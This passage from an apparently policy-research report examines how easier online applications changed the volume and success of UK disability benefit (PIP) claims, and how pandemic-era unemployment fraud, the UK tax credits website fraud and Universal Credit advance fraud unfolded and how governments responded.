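| Refusals for not returning the health form | +37.4% | 31% to 44% | 62 |
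| Refusals for missing the assessment | +77.1% | 64% to 91% | 62 |
| Refusals after an assessment | +26.7% | 23% to 31% | 62 |
| Claims that scored zero points | +32.4% | 27% to 38% | 62 |
| Withdrawn claims | +152.5% | 134% to 173% | 62 |
| Requests for reconsideration after an assessment | +13.5% | 8% to 20% | 44 |
| Awards, counting those won at reconsideration | +5.5% | 1% to 10% | 44 |
| Appeals lodged | +11.9% | 5% to 20% | 35 |

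Withdrawals rose the most in percentage terms, but few people withdraw, so withdrawals account for only a small part of the extra claims. Registrations rose most at the start, by 25% until early December 2023, and by an average of 17% from January 2024. Some people may have learned about PIP itself from local publicity for the launch, and others may have claimed earlier than they otherwise would have.

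Only about 70% of claimants were eligible to use the website. The DWP excluded people claiming under the special rules for the end of life, people who needed an interpreter and people already on PIP, among others. It estimates that claims would have risen by 27% if everyone had been eligible and responded in the same way.

Phone claims fell by 26%. For every 100 claims that the DWP would have received anyway, 74 still came by phone and 26 moved online. There were also 19 additional online claims, about 42% of the online total. Online claimants were 39 years old on average, compared with 43 for other claimants, and 60% had worked in the month they applied, compared with 49% of the others. More than half of online claims arrived when the phone line was closed. This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory quite well, since the phone line had been hardest for people with jobs to use.

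Psychiatric conditions were the main disability for 39% of the online claimants who had an assessment, and for 37% of claimants in the control areas. The interviews might suggest a larger difference, because claimants often told the department's researchers that the call was a barrier, and one man took two weeks to make it.

### How often the extra claims succeed

We can't identify the individual claims that easier applications added, but we can estimate how many of them succeeded. In the year before the trial, 46% of claims in the test areas led to an award at the first decision. DWP's first summary, *Apply for PIP Digital Self-Serve* (2024), reported 22% more claims and 7% more awards. For every 100 claims before the trial, that means 22 extra claims and about three extra awards (7% of 46), so roughly 15% of the extra claims succeeded.

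But those two figures cover different periods. The 22% comes from the first 53 weeks and the 7% from the first 19, when claims were up by 25%. The table repeats the calculation with matching periods.

| Figures used | Extra claims per 100 | Extra awards | Success rate of extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims over 53 weeks, awards over 19 | 22 | 3.2 | 15% |
| Both over the first 19 weeks | 25 | 3.2 | 13% |
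| Both over the first 62 weeks | 19 | 2.1 | 11% |
| Both over the first 44 weeks, counting reconsiderations | 19 | 2.5 | 13% |

The best estimate is therefore that about 11% of the extra claims succeeded at the first decision, less than a quarter of the usual 46%. This figure is imprecise because it depends on an imprecise estimate of the rise in awards. At the bottom of the confidence interval for awards, almost none of the extra claims succeeded. At the top, awards rose by 9.3%, which would mean that about 23% of the extra claims succeeded, still only half the usual rate.

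Appeals are unlikely to close the gap. The department has not yet published their outcomes, but only about five in 100 ordinary claims lead to an appeal, so a 12% rise in appeals adds about 0.6 for every 100 ordinary claims. If claimants won two thirds of these, roughly their usual rate at PIP hearings, they would gain another 0.4 awards, and the success rate of the extra claims would rise from 13% to about 15%.

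A more serious problem is that the sum counts every award above 46 as the result of an extra claim. That is right only if people who switched from the phone to the website were as likely to get an award as they would have been by phone, and they may not have been. Before the launch, the DWP offered the online form to a small number of people who had already phoned to claim. They were six percentage points less likely to get an award than similar people who used the normal route.

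If the 26 switchers in our example also lost six percentage points, they received about 1.6 fewer awards. The 19 extra claims must then have produced about 3.6 awards instead of 2.1, a success rate of 19%. This correction is rough because the early test was small, so I would put the success rate between 10% and 20%.

The extra awards may also have been smaller than average. The average award in the test areas fell by £2.62 a week, and in April 2025 the average was £138. If the extra awards caused the whole fall, they averaged about £77 a week, close to the standard rate for daily living alone. But the online form could have lowered the switchers' awards too, and the DWP doubts that the fall would persist if everybody could claim online.

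The extra claims can still be reasonable for claimants, since an 11% chance of £77 a week is worth about £440 over a year. But the agency handled about nine claims for each extra award, compared with about two for each award before the trial. Some of the nine took little work because the person never returned the health form, but referrals for assessment rose almost as much as claims.

Claimants who applied online were less likely to dispute a refusal. Of every 100 online claims assessed, 61 failed and 15 led to a request for reconsideration, compared with 45 and 18 for other claims. People with weak cases may have accepted the result more readily. Having no way to request a reconsideration online could also have put online claimants off, though the claimants the department interviewed gave little sign of this.

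### Three American changes

The trial's result looks like strong support for friction as a filter, but American studies give quite different answers.

The closest comparison is iClaim, an online application for disability and retirement benefits that the Social Security Administration launched in December 2008. The agency's previous online form was cumbersome, and few people used it. The share of disability applications filed online rose from 15% in 2008 to more than half by 2014. *The Effect of Lower Transaction Costs on Social Security Disability Insurance Application* (Foote, Grosz and Rennane, 2018) compared counties with better and worse access to high-speed internet between 2004 and 2011, since a better website should matter more where people can use it.

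In a county whose access was one standard deviation above average, a fairly typical gap between counties, applications rose by an extra 1.6%, appeals by 2.8% and awards by 2%. Before the change, awards in well-connected counties equalled about 30% of applications. If the extra awards all came from the extra applications, about 38% of those applications succeeded, which would mean the new applicants had slightly better cases than the old ones.

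That "if" matters a lot because iClaim also let claimants and their lawyers file appeals online, so some people who would have applied anyway may have won only because appealing became easier. The breakdown by age and place suggests something like this happened. Applications rose most among people over 55 and in rural areas, while awards rose most among people aged 30 to 44 and in cities. Foote and colleagues conclude that some of the older applicants did not qualify. iClaim also launched during the Great Recession, which pushed up disability claims, but unemployment did not rise more in the better-connected counties.

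Deshpande and Li studied the opposite change, the closure of 118 Social Security field offices, where people can get help with applying. They compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs a few years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people who ended up with a benefit fell by 16%.

Each postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter. The ratio suggests that about 79% of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about 55% of applications in the control areas. The true figure could be lower, because some people may have applied without help and failed when they would otherwise have succeeded. Still, many of the people who stayed away clearly had good cases.

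Most of these people were not among the most severely disabled. The table groups applicants by the outcome of their claims, which the study uses to measure severity.

| Outcome of the claim | Fall in applications after an office closed |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Approved only on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, with recovery possible or expected | 17% |
| Approved at first, with recovery not expected | 3% |

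So friction removed few hopeless claims and many that were good but hard to prove. Applications from people who had not finished high school fell by 14%, compared with 5% for college graduates. Longer waits and processing times at the remaining offices explained more than half of the fall in applications, while extra driving distance explained only 4%. Deshpande and Li use people's willingness to give up a likely benefit to calculate that these people valued the time they avoided spending at about $100 an hour. That is far more than the £13 used in earlier examples here, which suggests that much of the burden of applying is something other than time.

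Whether the closures did harm overall depends on who deserves support. By the government's standard of disability, the closures' social costs were 5.4 times their benefits. If only the most severely disabled people deserve support, the benefits slightly exceed the costs.

The third study is a randomised trial involving food stamps. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) worked with a charity to find about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, and were probably entitled to food stamps but did not receive them. One group received a letter telling them so, another received the letter and an offer of help by phone, and a third received nothing. Within nine months, 6% of the group that received nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received only the letter and 18% of those who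 were also offered help.

About 75% of applications succeeded in each of the three groups, so the extra ones were no weaker legally. But the people who made them were less needy: they qualified for smaller payments, had been ill less often and were more likely to speak English as their main language. The help reached people who could manage a phone call. About 70% of those who received letters never called, and they looked needier than those who did.

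### Why the results differ

| Change | Effect on applications | Effect on awards | Success rate of the claims added or lost | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP claims go online | +19% | +4.5% | 11% to 19% | 46% |
| US disability claims go online | +1.6% | +2% | Up to about 38% | About 30% |
| US field offices close | −10% | −16% | About 79% | About 55% |
| Help with food stamps | Roughly tripled | Roughly tripled | About 75% | About 75% |

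The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the PIP rates count only first decisions, while the American disability figures include people who won on appeal. But that difference can't explain a gap between 11% and 79%.

A better explanation is that each change affected a different obstacle to applying. The PIP website removed the need to make a phone call and wait for a form in the post. Those steps hinder some ill people, but they also stop people who are merely curious or busy. A field office provides staff who explain the questions and help to find medical records. People who need that help to apply may have strong cases and little schooling. When it disappears, they can't solve the problem by applying at a more convenient time.

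The pool of potential claimants matters at least as much. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo wrote only to people whose records suggested that they were entitled, so a high success rate was almost guaranteed. The DWP opened its website to most adults in the area. Many more people who have never claimed PIP have a mild condition than a severe one. If even a small share of those with mild conditions apply, they can outnumber the entitled people who were waiting for an easier way to apply.

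The strength of the added claims also depends on how well people can judge their own chances. Someone can compare their income with a limit, but it is harder to know whether their back pain would score the eight points needed for PIP. Some PIP claimants assume that a diagnosis is enough. A difficult application probably deters some others who assume the same, and they apply once it becomes easier.

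Friction can improve targeting when the alternative is automatic enrolment. In an experiment by Alatas and colleagues (2016), which Deshpande and Li describe, the Indonesian government either enrolled households in a welfare programme automatically or made them apply in person. The requirement to apply mainly kept out better-off households. So there is no general answer to whether easier applications bring in weaker claims. For PIP, the trial is by far the best guide, and it suggests that most of the people a website brings in will not qualify.

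### Refusals and fraud

Most refused PIP claimants can't simply be treated as failed fraudsters. About 63% of new PIP claims failed in the quarter to April 2026. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts fraud at 1.4% of PIP spending in 2025–26, or about £400 million. The first figure is a share of claims and the second a share of money, but the gap between them is large enough to support this conclusion.

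The fraud figure is rising, though. It was 0.4% in 2024–25, and Big Issue's *Almost no recorded cases of disability benefit fraud despite DWP crackdown* gives 0% for the year before. The latest increase is too large to be chance, but 1.2 of the 1.4 percentage points came from people who had not reported that their condition had improved. They may have been honest when they applied, so the increase does not point to false applications.

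The department's reviewers check a sample of people who already receive the benefit, so the sample leaves out anyone who lies on the form and is turned down by the assessor. The 1.4% is an estimate of how much money is lost to fraud, and we can't use it to count how many people attempt it.

A companion report with the same title, DWP's *Apply for PIP Digital Self-Serve* (2026), describes how the department's decision-makers reviewed 23 online claims and 16 claims made by other routes that had been refused with zero points. Many of the decision-makers saw no noticeable difference between the two groups. Typically, the claim had little medical evidence and no sign that a specialist was involved, and the claimant seemed to be coping.

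The department seems undecided about claimants' motives. It writes in its impact evaluation that easier access is potentially increasing speculative claims, but in the companion report it finds no evidence that a zero-point claim is the same as a speculative one. Its researchers interviewed 20 people who had claimed online, and most had planned to apply before they discovered the website. But people can plan to apply and then never make the call, and not many would tell a government researcher that their claim was speculative.

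Reviewers could learn more by checking awards from the test areas a year or two later. If awards to online claimants were wrong more often than other awards, easier access would be letting in false claims as well as weak ones. The published figures don't allow this comparison.

### From an easier form to a chatbot

The trial is a reasonable guide to one part of AI's effect, because the website and a chatbot both make it easier to apply. If an AI agent spares people the phone call and the postal form, it will probably attract a group similar to the one the website attracted, and most of their applications will probably fail.

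But the website left claimants to write their own answers, and may have made those answers worse. Decision-makers found that online forms sometimes contained less detail than paper ones. Some thought this was because the online version had fewer prompts, and others thought people took more care over a paper form they had waited for. A chatbot would probably add detail, which could help both people with weak claims and people who qualify but explain themselves badly.

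A chatbot that drafts the health form and sends reminders might also reduce the number of people who drop out before assessment. Only 75 of every 100 online claims reached an assessment, compared with 86 of every 100 other claims. Fewer dropouts might lead to more awards, but would also lead to more assessments, each of which costs the agency far more than a form that the claimant never returns.

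AI could also reach different people. Claimants in the trial usually found the website while looking up how to claim PIP, so they already had it in mind. A chatbot can mention PIP to someone who has only asked about back pain or a gas bill. It is unknown whether such people have stronger or weaker cases than the trial's extra claimants. The trial also excluded most people who apply through somebody else, which may be the closest existing equivalent to applying through an AI agent.

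Better-written answers may make the largest difference to claims that people would have made anyway. In the trial, 19 extra claims produced about two extra awards. If better-written answers raised the success rate of the original 100 claims from 46% to 48%, they would also add about two awards, without any new claimants. The trial couldn't have detected this effect because people in both the test and control areas could use the same chatbots.

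## How US unemployment benefits were defrauded in the pandemic, and what states did

The DWP made it easier to apply for PIP but still decided each claim before paying. In spring 2020, American states paid a new unemployment benefit largely on the claimant's word, and within weeks criminals were claiming it in other people's names. The highest official estimate of pandemic unemployment fraud is $135 billion.

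### What changed in March 2020

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance under federal rules. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary claim works. The state notifies the former employer, who can object that the worker quit or was fired for misconduct. If the two accounts differ, an official questions one or both sides. An employer can also point out that the supposed claimant still works there.

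The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for people outside this system, such as the self-employed and contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compares the two in its 2024 report *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*.

| | Ordinary insurance | PUA until December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
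| Who could claim | People who had lost a job with an employer | Self-employed people, contractors and others whom ordinary insurance didn't cover |
| Proof of past work | Wage records and the employer's reply | The claimant's own statement |
| Who could contradict the claim | The employer | Often nobody |

Congress also made each claim worth more by adding $600 a week in federal money to both kinds of benefit until the end of July 2020. The average PUA payment was $232 a week before the supplement, so a typical PUA claimant received about $832.

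States could also backdate PUA claims to the week the claimant said they became eligible. This helped honest people who had waited weeks for states to set up the programme, but it also let a false claim bring in a large sum at once. The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) describes a claim from 3 August 2020 by someone who reported being out of work since 2 February. The agency paid almost $22,000 for the earlier weeks and could never confirm the claimant's identity.

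States were under great pressure to pay quickly. California received nearly 2.4 million claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as a year earlier. Nationally, the share of payments arriving on time fell from 90% to 52%, according to Magesh and colleagues.

Washington State dropped the usual unpaid first week, which had given its fraud-detection software time to run, so many payments went out before the software had checked them. The State Auditor's Office concluded in *Washington's Unemployment Benefit Programs in 2020* that the change probably had little effect on how many fraudsters got paid but increased how much they received.

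The Labor Department told states not to ask PUA applicants for proof of employment. On 26 May its inspector general warned that relying only on self-certification increased the risk of fraud. The department replied on 5 June that the programme required nothing more.

### Why identity fraud spread so quickly

A thief with a list of stolen identities can file hundreds of claims, while someone who lies about their own work puts their own name on the claim and can usually collect only one benefit at a time. Such lists were easy to find because data breaches had exposed the personal details of many millions of Americans. The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax alone affected more than 145 million people. Applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) had to provide little that a thief with these details wouldn't have.

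In Washington, suspicious claims began to rise sharply within a week of PUA money becoming available. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Fraud Investigation Report* (2021) attributes $643 million of the state's losses in 2020 to impostors and less than $4 million to people who claimed under their own names. Identity fraud therefore made up about 99% of the money the state had classified as stolen. The true share was probably lower, because a state can discover a stolen identity when the victim complains, but may never find out that a self-employed person who claimed under their own name had plenty of work.

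Honest claims could not explain some of the totals. Arizona and Nevada at times had more unemployment claims than workers (CalMatters, 2023). GAO found one email address linked to more than 2,000 payments.

Regular unemployment insurance was also defrauded, partly because many warning signs went unreviewed. Between March and November 2020, California found 840,000 matches between claims and employers' records, each a sign that the claimant might be working or using a stolen identity. Staff had dealt with only 113,000 of them by the end of November. The process ran on paper, and payments usually continued until staff reviewed the match.

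California also had a daily list of suspicious claims, often with more than a thousand names. Two employees had to go through it and stop the payments by hand. The agency automated this in late July, after more than 5.6 million claims had arrived. It didn't start acting until September on addresses with unusually many claims, including one with more than 1,700.

### How much was stolen

Official figures differ by a factor of more than 50, mostly because they count different things.

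| Estimate | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Department, 2022 | $2.2 billion | Payment errors that were probably fraudulent, leaving out the four emergency programmes |
| States, to March 2023 | $5.3 billion | Fraudulent overpayments that states had identified and reported |
| GAO, December 2022 | Over $60 billion | The low end of the estimated fraud rate in ordinary insurance, applied to all programmes |
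| GAO, September 2023 | $100 billion to $135 billion | A review of sampled payments, data matching and a statistical model |

The first two figures greatly understate total fraud. As GAO points out, the Labor Department's figure omits PUA and the other emergency programmes, where much of the fraud took place. The states' figure includes only fraud they had found, and a state that couldn't investigate its suspicious claims would report very little.

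GAO extrapolated its $60 billion estimate cautiously, assuming that fraud was no more common in the emergency programmes than in ordinary unemployment insurance, and warned readers to interpret the figure carefully. It later found higher fraud rates in PUA, which helps explain why its second estimate was so much larger.

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud accounted for 11% to 15% of all benefits paid from April 2020 to May 2023. MeriTalk, a technology news site, puts total benefits for that period at about $900 billion. For the estimate, GAO drew on a sample of 2,540 Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) payments and examined 260 of them in detail. It read the states' case files and looked for signs of fraud such as a dead person's Social Security number or unreported wages.

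The Labor Department objected that GAO's model "likely overestimates" fraud, as Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports. An official also said GAO had relied on a small sample and measured the risk of fraud instead of fraud itself, according to The Washington Times (2023).

The objection about the sample is partly valid. If 15% of a simple random sample of 260 payments looked fraudulent, the true share could plausibly be from about 11% to 19%. But GAO's range already accounts for sampling error, so I am more concerned about whether its reviewers judged the payments correctly. They could mistake an honest failure to report wages for fraud, or miss a careful lie about a lost business. I would treat $100 billion as a reasonable central guess, and even the cautious figure of $60 billion would be an enormous loss.

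### Washington stops all payments

In late April 2020, a federal contact told a fraud investigator in Washington State that people who still had jobs appeared to be claiming unemployment benefits. Reports multiplied over the next few weeks. On 14 May, the state's Employment Security Department announced that it would hold all payments for up to two days while it took extra steps to verify claims.

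La Corte reported in *Washington's unemployment system sees a spike in impostors* that about 1.3 million people had filed the week before. If most of them were due a payment, the pause briefly delayed payments to hundreds of thousands of honest claimants. The auditor's fraud report doesn't count these claimants.

On 20 May the state replaced the general pause with a narrower power. The Washington Employment Security Department's emergency rule, *WSR 20-12-002* (2020), let it suspend a weekly payment if it suspected fraud, but only until the end of the following week. If it hadn't refused the claim by then, it had to pay. This deadline kept honest claimants from waiting indefinitely when officials were too busy to review their cases.

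These measures seem to have worked. The auditor found that the state made no significant payments to impostors after the May attack, even though demand for benefits stayed high for the rest of the year. The pause, the new rule and several new checks came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The later checks probably delayed honest claimants more than the pause did. The auditor said they helped control the fraud but slowed payments considerably. The Columbian reported that in early December 2020, 1.8% of people who had filed since March were still waiting for the department to resolve their claims. The checks caused only part of the delay, because the number of claims per specialist had risen almost thirtyfold early in the pandemic.

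The auditor and the department agreed on a loss of about $647 million but disagreed about another $460 million in claims that the auditor called "questionable". The department replied that some of these came from people who had not sent documents in time or had not yet answered its messages. When it reran the figures a month later, the amount linked to possible impostors had fallen from $458 million to about $222 million. Adding the flagged claims to confirmed fraud would therefore have overstated the loss.

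### New checks across the country

Most states added checks during 2020. GAO surveyed states about these checks in 2023, and 47 states and the District of Columbia replied. The table gives the share that reported using each check for PUA. GAO did not verify the answers, and some states may have applied a check to only some claims.

| Check | April 2020 | June 2020 | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
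| Government-issued identity documents | 35% | 58% | 85% |
| Identity proofing by an outside company | 19% | 29% | 79% |
| National data hub for comparing claims | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Checks on the applicant's internet address | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Analysis of unusual patterns in claims | 44% | 58% | 92% |

In December 2020, Congress required people claiming Pandemic Unemployment Assistance to document their past work and to confirm every week that they were still out of work because of the pandemic. It also required states to have procedures for verifying claimants' identities. The demand for proof of work was the bigger change, because 77% of the surveyed states were already checking identity documents by then, and the share rose to only 85% by the following May.

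GAO did not estimate how much fraud the law prevented or how many honest claimants it delayed. Its case files suggest the new requirements were useful but easy to apply badly. One state accepted a tax form with several fonts and a Social Security number that wasn't the applicant's. In another case, the claimant passed the identity check but sent documents showing work in a different state. The payments continued for months and came to more than $13,000.

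Some states also checked identity only on new claims. One claimant applied in July 2020, a month before the state introduced identity proofing, and was never checked. The state paid the claim for 65 weeks, again more than $13,000 in total, despite several signs of fraud. Exempting existing claims spared honest claimants an extra step, but it also meant that states kept paying impostors who had applied before the checks began.

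Outside companies introduced facial matching, which compares an applicant's face with the photograph on an identity document. That makes fraud much harder for a thief who has only a name and a number. California began using one of these companies, ID.me, in October 2020. Its chief executive told CBS News in January 2021 that it had blocked nearly 20,000 fraudulent claims since New Year's Day. ID.me sells the service, and its figure doesn't show how many honest people gave up or failed the check. Harvin reported long waits for verification that month.

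States also shared data, because a thief could use the same identity or bank account to file claims in several states. A national data hub compares claims and can flag a bank account that appears in many of them. All states and territories had joined the hub by 2024.

A person still needs to review claims that match prison records. California, which did not regularly compare claims with prison records, estimated that it had paid $810 million on about 45,000 claims in prisoners' names. When Washington ran a similar comparison for most of 2020, it flagged about 1,500 claims. The department said that only 67 of these were newly discovered fraud, worth $83,950 in total. It had already flagged the others or found them not to be fraudulent.

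### California suspends more than a million claims

California's agency paid about $111 billion in benefits between March and December 2020. About $10.4 billion of this went to 597,000 claims for which the agency later couldn't confirm the claimant's identity. The agency stopped another 1.6 million such claims before paying anything, and the auditor estimated that this saved $12.8 billion.

Part of the loss came from an attempt to speed up payments. From April to August, the agency waived a safeguard that stopped payment when staff doubted a claimant's identity, because it mistakenly believed other safeguards would catch the same claims. It paid over $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims that it later considered potentially fraudulent, and $490 million on 93,000 claims from people whose identities it eventually confirmed. Keeping the safeguard would therefore have saved a great deal of money,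 but it would have delayed more genuine claimants than suspected impostors.

The agency then took several drastic steps. The table's figures come from the state auditor and the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature. The same person could be counted in more than one row.

| Action | Number affected | What the agency or others found later |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on benefit debit cards, September 2020 | 344,000 accounts | A consultant rated 72,000 as low risk |
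| Suspension of flagged claims, around 1 January 2021 | 1.1 million claims | 600,000 were legitimate |
| Refusals for missing information during the pandemic | 3.4 million claims | Claimants appealed about 200,000 and won 78% of those appeals |

The agency had no plan to unfreeze the cards. After claimants told reporters that they couldn't pay bills or buy food, it asked Bank of America to release all 344,000 accounts, including those it still had reason to suspect. The bank refused until the agency had verified each person. By 10 December, more than two months later, the agency had verified about 7,500 people.

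The January suspension was larger. After a consultant reviewed nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud, the agency stopped paying those it had flagged and did not warn the claimants. The agency told CBS News that it wanted to avoid paying a new $300 weekly federal supplement on fraudulent claims. Flagged claimants who turned out to be legitimate went several weeks without benefits.

About 55% of the suspended claims were therefore false positives, which can easily happen when a check covers millions of mostly honest claims. The share would be 43% using the 1.4 million suspensions that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) counted at the time. The other 500,000 or so suspended claims may include some from honest people who never received the message or couldn't complete the identity check.

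The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the agency should have given people 30 days' notice before stopping their payments. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent and still drawing $532 a week (the average PUA payment plus the $300 supplement), paying them for another 30 days would have cost about $1.1 billion. At the same rate, a three-week suspension withheld about $960 million from the 600,000 legitimate claimants. They could get this money back later, but they had rent to pay in the meantime.

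A cheaper compromise might have been to warn everyone and give priority to people who answered. The agency could also have suspended the most suspicious claims first, such as those from addresses with hundreds of claimants.

The refusals for missing information affected even more people. The agency was demanding documents by post while each of its field offices had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail and fewer than 1% of callers reached anyone. It therefore couldn't tell impostors who had no documents from claimants whose documents were in the unopened mail. The 78% success rate on appeal can't be applied to all 3.4 million refusals, because impostors had good reason not to appeal.

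### Recoveries, prosecutions and the checks that stayed

Washington recovered about $370 million by March 2021, or 57% of its confirmed loss, with help from banks and federal agencies. This was exceptional, since all states together had recovered only $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments by March 2023, about 1% of GAO's estimate of the fraud. Even if that total has since grown tenfold, about nine tenths of the money remains unrecovered.

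California later raised its estimate of its losses to roughly $20 billion, of which it had recovered $2 billion, according to California Insider. The state auditor had predicted that the original $10.4 billion estimate would grow as more identity checks failed.

The Labor Department inspector general's investigations had led to more than 1,200 indictments or initial charges by January 2023, and the office was still opening over 100 new matters a week. One person who filed about 250 false PUA claims was sentenced to 75 months in prison and ordered to repay $1.6 million. Such cases can deter people whom investigators can identify. But Washington State alone recorded about 192,000 impostor claims, including some it stopped before payment, so prosecutors could not have prosecuted most of them individually.

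PUA and its requirement for proof of past work ended in September 2021. The data hub remained in use and now covers ordinary unemployment claims. When GAO reported in 2024, the Labor Department still couldn't require states to compare claims with particular federal records, though it had asked Congress for that power. Congress had also cut hundreds of millions of dollars for state fraud prevention in a 2023 deal on the federal debt, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

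California kept its stronger identity checks despite opposition. Associated Press' *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* reports that the governor asked for tens of millions of dollars to continue fighting fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office urged lawmakers to refuse because the tools made it harder for honest people to get paid. The director of the state unemployment agency answered that critics underestimated how much identity theft continued. California has since put $931 million towards new technology, although Government Technology reports that the agency still relies on its old database.

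Faster processing would help an agency check claims without delaying people, but AI has not yet clearly made processing faster. Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials liked the tool, but in a randomised trial it did not improve their work or speed it up.

### Fraud before generative AI

The worst of this fraud happened before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A chatbot would have saved the thieves little effort, because a PUA claim consisted largely of personal details and ticked boxes, and they could automate applications without one. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, says Maryland faced half a million fraud attempts in May and June 2021, which it attributes to networks of automated accounts.

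Fraud was more common in PUA than in ordinary unemployment insurance, although both had a surge in claims and paid the same $600 supplement. This is the best evidence that missing verification mattered, because PUA claimants usually had no employer who could contradict them. The comparison is imperfect, since the two programmes served different people. Washington's experience also suggests that verification mattered, because large payments to impostors stopped there while legitimate claims were still high.

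The effect of payment size on fraud is harder to separate from other factors. Washington's agency thought that its high benefits and early launch had made it a target. In California, PUA claims fell considerably after the agency stopped backdating them automatically in September 2020, though the auditor could not show that the change caused the drop. With backdating, a thief who can collect six months of benefits at once loses much less if the agency blocks the claim a week later.

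These events are a much better guide to how AI will affect emergency benefits that governments pay on self-certification than to how it will affect PIP, where an impostor would have to get through a decision about their health before being paid. In a self-certified programme, AI could produce supporting documents without the mismatched fonts, but it couldn't make a genuine employer confirm a false job.

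Some signs suggest that criminals adapted. Officials in two states noticed thieves taking over valid PUA claims instead of filing new ones, and the Niskanen Center reports that fraudsters in Colorado registered more than 7,000 fictitious employers. Either could have been a response to tighter checks or a method that criminals were using anyway. In one of the two states, extra identity checks helped end the surge in stolen claims, which looks more like a successful fix than an arms race.

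## Fraud surges in Britain, Brazil and the US tax system

American states lost billions in 2020 because they paid unemployment claims before they knew who was claiming. Britain's tax authority had made a similar mistake 15 years earlier, when it let families claim tax credits online.

### The tax credits website

Tax credits topped up the incomes of families with children and of low-paid workers. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, paid about 5.3 million families £17.3 billion in 2005–06. From August 2002 people could claim online as well as on paper. *The Comptroller and Auditor General's Standard Report* (Bourn, 2006) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Bourn was then head of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending.

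The website checked some of the claimant's details against HMRC's records but didn't ask for a passport or a bank statement, so a thief using a real person's details passed the check. The thief could also file many claims quickly without meeting anybody.

HMRC noticed attempted fraud through the website at the end of 2004. It told ministers in June 2005 but thought its existing checks were enough. Weekly claims, which had stayed below 10,000, began to climb in August and reached about 30,000 in November. HMRC closed the website on 2 December, after the DWP told it that criminals had many stolen identities.

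Some of those identities belonged to the DWP's own staff. According to Public Finance's *Huge level of tax credits fraud likely* (2005), criminals had obtained the National Insurance numbers of up to 13,000 employees and directed the payments into fake bank accounts. HMRC's chairman could not say how much money they had taken, but estimates ran to hundreds of millions of pounds.

The later official figures were lower. HMRC estimated that criminals made 62,000 false claims through the website in late 2005 and that it paid 33,000 of them, losing about £55 million, or roughly £1,700 per paid claim. It put its losses to organised fraud across the tax credits system at £131 million for the year. It stopped 143,000 suspect applications, but had already begun paying 52,000 of them.

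The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, blamed the design. A month after the website opened, the official responsible for online government issued mandatory rules on checking users' identities. The committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Second Report* found that the tax authority neither applied these rules nor reassessed the website's security in the next three years. The committee also criticised its approach of "paying claims now, and checking later".

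HMRC then carried out more of its checks before payment, raising their share from 16% in 2004–05 to 45% in 2005–06. It planned to add 200 staff to a compliance team of 1,200. Because criminals might switch to other routes, it also tightened its handling of paper claims and of reported changes of circumstances, and put fraud specialists in its call centres. Bourn's audit came out seven months after the closure, too soon to judge whether the criminals had switched.

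Stopping every claim that resembled the false ones would have hurt honest families. HMRC believed that 5,000 to 6,000 genuine claims in payment shared the same characteristics. About 33,000 claims in payment fitted the pattern at the November peak, so perhaps one in six was genuine. Closing the website avoided harming families already receiving money, but everyone else lost the online route. The committee did not expect the site to reopen before the summer of 2008.

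The attack was also small compared with ordinary losses. HMRC estimated that claimants' mistakes and fraud cost between £1.06 billion and £1.28 billion in 2003–04, eight to ten times what organised criminals took in 2005–06. Better identity checks would have done little to stop real parents from failing to report a partner or some of their income.

Bourn's audit also covers a tax fraud that came much closer to an arms race. In "missing trader" fraud, criminals obtain goods free of VAT, sell them with the tax added and disappear without paying it over. New measures in 2003 helped reduce the losses, but the criminals then set up more complicated chains of transactions to avoid detection. HMRC's estimate of the losses rose from £1.06–1.73 billion in 2003–04 to £1.12–1.9 billion in 2004–05. The ranges overlap a lot, but later signs also pointed to an increase. HMRC responded by seeking permission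 to change who pays the tax on goods such as mobile phones, and Bourn warned that the criminals might move to other goods.

### Universal Credit's two fraud problems

Universal Credit has since replaced tax credits. A new claimant normally waits about five weeks for the first payment but can ask for an advance, a loan that the DWP recovers from later payments. In 2018 the DWP let people request advances online, and some received the money before anyone at a jobcentre had met them.

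Criminals made claims with stolen details, or persuaded people to hand over their details in return for a share of what the criminals called a grant. They took some or all of the advance, and the person named on the claim owed the money. The scheme became public in the summer of 2019, and that September the DWP began requiring most new claimants to visit a jobcentre before it paid an advance. This was sensible, because a thief with 100 stolen identities can't easily send 100 different people to an interview.

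The pandemic undid much of this six months later. Claims rose sharply, jobcentres closed to most visitors, and the DWP accepted more of what claimants told it without seeing documents. It later restored the checks.

The official fraud figures do not show how much the advances scheme cost. The DWP reviews a sample of benefit payments each year, but it leaves out advances because they are loans rather than part of the benefit. The figures do cover the period after the DWP relaxed its checks. In the table, overpayments include honest mistakes by claimants and officials as well as fraud.

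| Financial year | Share of Universal Credit spending overpaid | Share of all DWP benefit spending overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Similar to 2025–26 | 2.4%, or 3.1% including tax credits |
| 2021–22 | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| 2023–24 | 12.4% | 3.6% |
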